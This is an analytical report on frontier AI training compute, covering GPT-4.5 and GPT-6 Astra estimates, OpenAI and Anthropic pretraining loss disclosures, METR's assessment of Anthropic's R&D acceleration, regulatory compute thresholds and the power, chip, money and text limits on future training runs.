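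tmychow argues that such comparisons hide the effect of pretraining compute. OpenAI had spent the two years after GPT-4 improving its smaller models in other ways, so users compared GPT-4.5 with those models and not with GPT-4.

To isolate the effect of compute, tmychow used eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so their training methods probably changed little. tmychow fitted a line relating their pretraining compute to their benchmark scores, then extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. A second calculation, which started from GPT-4 and combined the tenfold rise in compute with two years of fourfold annual efficiency gains, gave very similar results.

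Epoch AI's benchmark estimate suggests the opposite. A model on its curve would need 6.4e25 FLOP to match GPT-4.5's scores. If training GPT-4.5 took 2.6e26 FLOP, it performed like a model trained with a quarter of that compute. The standard was stricter than tmychow's, because Epoch AI fitted the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But a fourfold gap is within the method's 90 per cent interval, so it could be an error in the estimate.

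Neither comparison separates pretraining from post-training, because OpenAI hasn't released the base model. Both also depend on how much compute GPT-4.5 took to train. The model did well for its compute if the true figure was near the bottom of the hardware range, but badly if it was near the top.

The evidence fits a modest gain from GPT-4.5's pretraining better than a failure. The model's 10-point lead over GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index equals about 20 months of progress at the rate for models without reasoning training. But GPT-4.5 was poor value for users once reasoning models performed better at lower prices. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists its prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, and OpenAI announced a month and a half after release that it would withdraw the model.

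### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI considered why OpenAI hadn't used its new post-training methods in a run as large as GPT-4.5's. OpenAI could have applied them to GPT-4.5 itself, or given a smaller model enough post-training to bring its total training compute up to GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time for either. Both would have required many more experiments and a large supply of good practice tasks, and large models take longer to run on those tasks. Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, though it could have made one by distilling a larger model.

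Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, partly because post-training would soon be such a large share of the total that expanding it would add a lot of compute. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, including at its new data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of pretraining data or practice tasks could limit the growth in compute.

On the available estimates, the forecast was right. GPT-6 Astra's 9.4e26 FLOP is above the top of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI didn't return to its old pace of 100 times more compute per whole version number, which would have put GPT-6 at 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1e29 FLOP. The estimated increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 45-fold over three and a half years, or about threefold a year.

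### Why the largest runs often haven't produced the best models

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". If OpenAI's methods were eight times as efficient on the tested skills, that would have more than offset the difference in compute.

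A company that commits most of its chips to one large run also has fewer left for the experiments that make training more efficient. It has to choose a training recipe before the run begins, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before making such a large bet.

A model with a long training run can also be out of date by the time it comes out. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, so the run ended around the time OpenAI released its first reasoning models. GPT-4.5 came out five months later without reasoning training. Developers could try the new methods sooner on smaller models, which are quicker and cheaper to run.

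How a developer divides compute also matters, because two models with nearly the same total can have very different training. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Yet Epoch AI's estimate of total training compute was only 8 per cent higher for Grok 4, a difference much smaller than the error in either estimate.

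GPT-6 Astra came closer to having both the most compute and the best results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index and 5 points behind Fable 5.1.

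Compute explains little of Astra's lead over Grok 4. Astra scored almost 19 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index with an estimated 1.9 times the compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Companies also avoid very large models because they cost more to run. tmychow expects this to change as models reason at greater length, because a more capable model may need fewer tokens to solve a problem. Results for GPT-6 Astra partly support this. Artificial Analysis found that on coding tasks it used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 2 points higher. The cost was about the same, although OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token. On the broader Intelligence Index, the saving in tokens was too small to make up for the higher price.

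## What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about their own training

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models on 22 November 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic published its own losses and an upper limit on the compute used for most of its recent models. Outsiders had previously had to guess these figures. Neither company gave the training compute of any single model, so outsiders still have to infer how much of the progress came from larger training runs.

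### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most AI methods as ways to harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a huge body of text. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. As a first step, he published OpenAI's losses, though he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

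The figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each one on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. The first two losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest from 机器之心.

| Model | Release | Loss | Change from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | – |
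| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | −0.034 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | −0.008 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | −0.149 |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | −0.178 |

A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 40 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss corresponds to about 47 per cent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a far lower loss than either.

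Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the curve for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers only about nine months and leaves out the unreleased model. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

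### Possible errors in the curve

Toby Ord, the philosopher who questioned the returns to reinforcement learning, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, is a possible source of error. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more text and is harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the old tokens, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be 0.051 instead of 0.006. Pretraining would then have improved more before 2026 than the curve shows, and the later break would be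 less sharp.

A change of tokenizer is a much weaker explanation for the fall in 2026. A new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 19 per cent more tokens to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 with no real improvement, but developers have generally moved towards fewer, longer tokens.

The loss also depends on the test text. A developer that puts more code into its training data will usually get a lower loss on code, even if the model hasn't improved at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. Losses on other kinds of text would show how general OpenAI's improvement is, but Pachocki's main figures cover only code.

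### Explanations for the fall

If the fall is real, it may still be a one-time recovery. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The date matches the break in METR's chart. On this account, OpenAI applied its accumulated research, then did a few larger runs on chips it hadn't been able to use well before. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra.

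gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. It matters for forecasts because a developer can apply two years of stored research only once. Pachocki is more optimistic about what comes next. overfeed.news reports his view that a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

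Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on LessWrong, suggests in a reply to backslashN that both companies' curves have many small steps partly because OpenAI and Anthropic continue to pretrain existing models and release new versions along the way. A later version would then have a lower loss because it has had more training, even if the developer has found no better method.

### How much compute the fall would have taken

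GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much loss used to fall with extra compute. It took about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and its loss is 0.034 lower. At 0.034 for each factor of ten, a year's fall of 0.156 would take

0.156 / 0.034 = 4.6 factors of ten

or about 39,000 times the compute. OpenAI can't have increased its training compute by anything close to that. The outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is only 3.6 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. If GPT-6.2 Astra took a similar amount, the same rate would give a fall of 0.019, a sixth of the actual difference of 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even ten times GPT-4.5's compute would account for less than a third.

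Better data and training methods are the most likely source of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 at small scale and found that data mattered more. The same may be true of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much data and methods each contributed.

The figure of 39,000 is too sensitive to its inputs to be treated as a measured compute multiplier. OpenAI's loss for GPT-4 is rounded, so the drop to GPT-4.5 could be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.039, which puts the multiplier between 10,000 and 240,000. If a new tokenizer also reduced the token count by 5 per cent, as in the earlier example, the multiplier falls to about 80. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improved methods, so compute alone may have lowered the loss by less than 0.034. But if OpenAI was having trouble with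 large pretraining runs at the time, a well-run tenfold increase in compute might have lowered it by more.

The calculation also uses a constant fall in loss for each tenfold increase in compute, but in the scaling experiments each increase removed a constant fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gains got smaller. With a limited supply of text, OpenAI's old recipe might never have reached 0.761, whatever the budget. The calculation still shows that compute alone is an implausible explanation, unless most of the measured fall is an error.

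### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's losses back to its first model. The table gives some of the losses that 机器之心 reported, along with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index. The losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
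| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
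| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, but much less than OpenAI's. Its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the seven months to the November internal model, about twice the earlier rate. The speed-up is even smaller if only released models are counted. Anthropic had no flat stretch as long as OpenAI's, which fits gw's view that OpenAI was partly making up for lost time.

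Opus 5.5 is the most informative entry on model size. Anthropic's Opus models are smaller than its Fable models, yet Opus 5.5 has a lower loss and a higher capability score than Fable 5.1. Nesov infers that Anthropic had adopted new pretraining methods by then, and he estimates that they help about as much as tripling the compute. Opus 5.5 has fewer parameters, but it could have trained on far more text, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it took less compute than Fable 5.1.

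Loss captures only part of the progress in either company's models, since models with the same loss can differ widely after reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores among all open models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. He is unsure whether it applies to closed models.

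### Claude models below 1e26 FLOP

On the day Anthropic published its losses, its co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. According to backslashN, Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

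This is the most direct evidence from any leading developer that a new frontier model doesn't need ten times the compute of the last. The limit of 1e26 FLOP is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. It is well below the outside estimates for two models released in early 2025, GPT-4.5 (2.6e26) and Grok 3 (4.6e26). Some of Anthropic's models therefore advanced the frontier in 2026 with less compute than competitors had used more than a year before.

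The word "most" allows for large exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having taken more than 1e26 FLOP. The models below the limit would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models still came from its largest runs. Nesov had assumed that the initial training run for the earlier Opus models used the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but now thinks 25,000 is more likely.

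The accounting could also leave out some compute. If Anthropic made one model by continuing to train another, a full count should include both stages. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of a larger Mythos model, and McCandlish's figure might not include the compute used to train that model. Learning from those outputs would not change the size of Opus 4.8's own run, but it would mean that Anthropic had needed the bigger Mythos run to produce Opus 4.8.

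According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, which he says accounts for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. So Anthropic's low figures for single runs don't imply that a company with few chips could have made the same models.

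### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A month earlier, an outside group, METR, had examined Anthropic's internal figures for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

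METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's capability index, the main measure, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

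METR examined whether larger training runs caused the speed-up, and was confident that it was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" (quoted in dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Growth in training compute could still have contributed to progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year, 4 from growth in training compute and 6 from better methods. If the pace doubles to 20 points while compute keeps growing at the old rate, compute still contributes 4 points and better methods now contribute 16. METR's finding rules out faster growth in compute as the cause of the extra 10 points, but it doesn't show how much compute was already contributing.

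dprkay also thinks that a jump in model size explains part of the pattern. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, and a chart with a single jump at Mythos fits the scores quite well if progress afterwards is also about 1.6 times as fast as before. One way to reconcile this with METR's conclusion is that Mythos Preview followed the existing trend in training compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. McCandlish's later statement, on Nesov's reading, fits that explanation.

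METR's tentative estimate is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives too little credit to the chips that researchers use for experiments. His argument uses a simple model of research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If AI doubles effective labour but R&D compute stays the same, progress is only 1.46 times as fast, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. To double the rate of progress, the company has to double its R&D compute too. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, and that allowing for the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The two estimates differ on the cause, but both are compatible with rapid progress from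 final training runs that grew no faster than before.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. METR's conclusion about training compute is still better informed than outside estimates, because METR saw Anthropic's own compute data.

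### Compute thresholds in laws and agreements

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 1e26 FLOP of training compute to define a frontier model and trigger safety obligations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. The three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be below the 1e26 threshold, including some that were among the best available. If Kaplan is right, a company could eventually stay at the frontier without crossing it.

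Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 1e25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller companies and help their richer rivals. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the compute of leading models at roughly 1e27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. His figure matches the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra but is more than ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

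Even the lower threshold would miss some capable models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 9.7e24 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8e24. As training becomes more efficient, models of a given capability also need less compute, so any fixed threshold misses more of them. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress.

The problem is more serious for international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal that would make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, while a run of 1e25 takes only 2,900. As the compute for a dangerous model falls, inspectors must find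 and monitor much smaller clusters. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Nesov thinks the effect depends on which capabilities an agreement is meant to prevent. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and newer methods need a third as much compute, matching it would still take about 1e26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. A compute limit could then still delay a covert project, but each improvement in methods would shorten the delay.

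Pachocki's proposal to limit loss would avoid this problem, because better methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same. But loss is easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, or struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's objection that customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier.

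Another approach is to regulate companies by their total research effort. Tadepalli's analysis favours limits on R&D compute, which would cover experiments as well as final runs. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced in December 2026, that takes this approach. The bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 1e25 FLOP. They would have to keep the share of their compute used for such research below a set limit. The spending test would exempt the smaller companies that Sacks is concerned about. But a developer that spent many billions on research could also be exempt if its largest run were no larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

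## Projections of training compute and their physical and financial limits

Forecasters project the compute of a future training run the same way outsiders estimate that of a finished one, by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, their utilisation and the length of the run. All four numbers are guesses for a future run, although the data centres that companies are already building narrow down the first two.

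### A worked example

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which means that its chips are together as fast as 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 100 days have 8.64 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run on the whole site would therefore take

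1.5 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 5.2e27 FLOP

This is about five and a half times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The whole site would have to train one model for six months to reach ten times Astra's compute.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed run length and utilisation. A 60-day run at 30 per cent utilisation would use 2.3e27 FLOP, and a 180-day run at 50 per cent would use 1.2e28, five times as much. A forecast in 8-bit operations is also about twice as high as one in 16-bit operations for the same chips and run length, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. xAI rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so it can't use the whole site for one run.

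### Waiting times for a tenfold increase

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold increase takes 12/log₁₀(g) months. The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's estimates of growth rates.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Months for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 17 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 4× | 20 |
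| The world's stock of AI computing capacity, in 2025 | 3× | 25 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 30 |
| AI computing power per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 69 |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 82 |

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. A model trained with ten times as much compute would follow in February 2028 if training compute grows fivefold a year, or in March 2029 if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in the largest known training run has only doubled in the 19 months since Grok 3, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take about five years.

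Training compute can't grow twice as fast as chip sales for long. Longer training runs account for a factor of about 1.4 a year of the difference, and the remaining factor of 1.4 has to come from giving the largest runs a bigger share of the world's chips. Neither run length nor that share can rise indefinitely.

Developers release models far more often than once per tenfold increase in training compute. The loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed cover 13 OpenAI models in about four years, or roughly one every four months. In four months, compute grows by a factor of 1.7 if it increases fivefold a year, and by 1.4 if it increases 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, a developer releasing models that often would release at least four, and perhaps seven, before its training compute had grown tenfold. Some of those models share the same pretraining, so new pretraining runs are less frequent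 than releases.

### How long a run can usefully last

Longer training gets more operations out of the same chips, but a developer that starts early has to use older chips and older methods. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L then gives

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year methods become 3 times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

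The faster methods improve, the shorter the best run becomes.

| Yearly gain in the efficiency of methods | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months |
| 3× | 8.6 months |
| 10× | 4.6 months |

Ho's best guess was that efficiency improves tenfold a year, but that includes gains from post-training. A developer can apply new post-training methods after a long pretraining run has finished, so the relevant rate is probably lower.

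Epoch AI expects run length to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A date late in that interval looks more likely if the largest runs still take only the three or four months that gw cites. If their length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, those runs would not reach 8.6 months until 2029 or 2030. Developers could then get two to three times more compute from longer runs, but only once. When runs stop getting longer, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the wait for a tenfold increase rises to 22 months, unless developers add chips faster.

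The argument assumes that a developer commits to its methods on the first day of a run. Developers that keep pretraining existing models, as Nesov suspects OpenAI and Anthropic do, could adopt some improvements as they go. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips during a run, so it left growth in training budgets out of the calculation.

### Power and chips

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI converts it into computing capacity.

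| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | About 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | About 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | About 1.7 million |

OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year, and its computing capacity grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025, slower than the earlier tripling.

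A 100-day run of 1e28 FLOP, almost eleven times the estimate for Astra, would take 2.9 million H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power, they would need about 3.2 GW. No existing site is large enough, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Developers can also link several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that wants a new one for a run in early 2029 has to start now.

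For still larger runs, the world's supply of chips becomes the main problem. A 100-day run of 1e29 FLOP would take 29 million H100-equivalents, and chipmakers had sold only about 20 million by the end of 2025.

Leading developers have been able to expand their computing capacity faster than chip production has grown because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. Including xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as selecting posts and advertisements on social media.

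Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their capacity each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5 times a year, in line with chip sales, they reach 80 per cent in three years. Once they reach that share, their capacity can grow only about as fast as the industry's.

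Epoch AI was more confident in 2024, when it studied whether power, chips, data and communication delays between chips would stop the growth of training runs before 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of 2030, which would continue growth of about four times a year. Reaching 2e29 FLOP by then from GPT-6 Astra's level would take growth of about 3.5 times a year, while growth at the rate of chip sales would give only 4.6e28 FLOP. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis also puts more weight on money, and concludes that the computing capacity behind frontier AI can't keep growing at this rate for long unless AI transforms the economy.

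### Money

Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5 times a year. For a single run, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate the cost as

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run with ten times Astra's compute would take about 6.5 billion H100-hours. At an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would cost $10 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so one such run would take 20 to 40 per cent of that. If computing power per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost would fall by more than half in two years.

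Companies also have to order data centres one to two years before they know what their revenue will be. Anthropic's Dario Amodei illustrated the risk with his own company (Fortune, 2026). Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at around $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, which could in theory justify committing a similar amount to data centres. But if Anthropic had committed that much and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". A company that orders cautiously to avoid this risk may have too few chips, even when its customers would have paid for more.

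Epoch AI expects industry-wide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, industry spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year for their capacity to keep growing fourfold, after allowing for the falling price of computing. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

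If spending stayed flat, progress would continue for a while, because companies would keep adding chips for years and chips would keep improving. But if growth came only from getting more compute per dollar, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years.

### Text

If r is the best number of tokens per active parameter, the formula C = 6ND gives the number of tokens that a balanced run needs:

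D = √(rC/6)

The best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is much higher for sparse models than for dense ones. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* gives a ratio of 240 for a model that activates one parameter in 32. Nesov calculates that such a model trained with 4e27 FLOP would do best with 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains about 240 trillion before filtering.

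Repeating text narrows the gap, since training on the same text up to about five times is nearly as good as training on fresh text. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, so five passes would give up to 200 trillion tokens. The next table shows the largest balanced run for that many tokens.

| Best tokens per active parameter | Largest balanced run on 200 trillion tokens |
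|---|---|
| 20 (the usual rule for dense models) | 1.2e28 FLOP |
| 60 | 4e27 FLOP |
| 240 | 1e27 FLOP |

The middle row replaces the ratio of 120 with the lower one that Nesov now thinks more likely for a model that activates one parameter in eight. He revised his estimate in December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed information about its training compute.

The limit on text is also soft. A developer with four times the compute in the table and no more text could train a model twice the best size for its budget. By the refitted Chinchilla formula for dense models, this would waste only about 15 per cent of the compute. If sparse models behave similarly, a shortage of text will at first make runs above about 1e28 FLOP less efficient, and will make them pointless only at larger scales. Developers may also have more text than they disclose, and reinforcement learning needs practice tasks rather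 than text.

### Competition for chips inside a developer

A company's total computing capacity can grow quickly while its final training runs hardly grow, because experiments and users also need chips. OpenAI's own figures are an example. When it trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, it had roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the run probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or 20 to 50 per cent of the total. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips are equal to about 250,000 H100s. That is only 15 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and probably a smaller share of its capacity by the time of the run.

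Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs from the models each company released, allowing for a one-quarter delay between spending and release.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
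|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs took less than a quarter of the spending at each of the three companies, although their budgets differ by a factor of 35. The shares are rough. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which is estimated to have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent.

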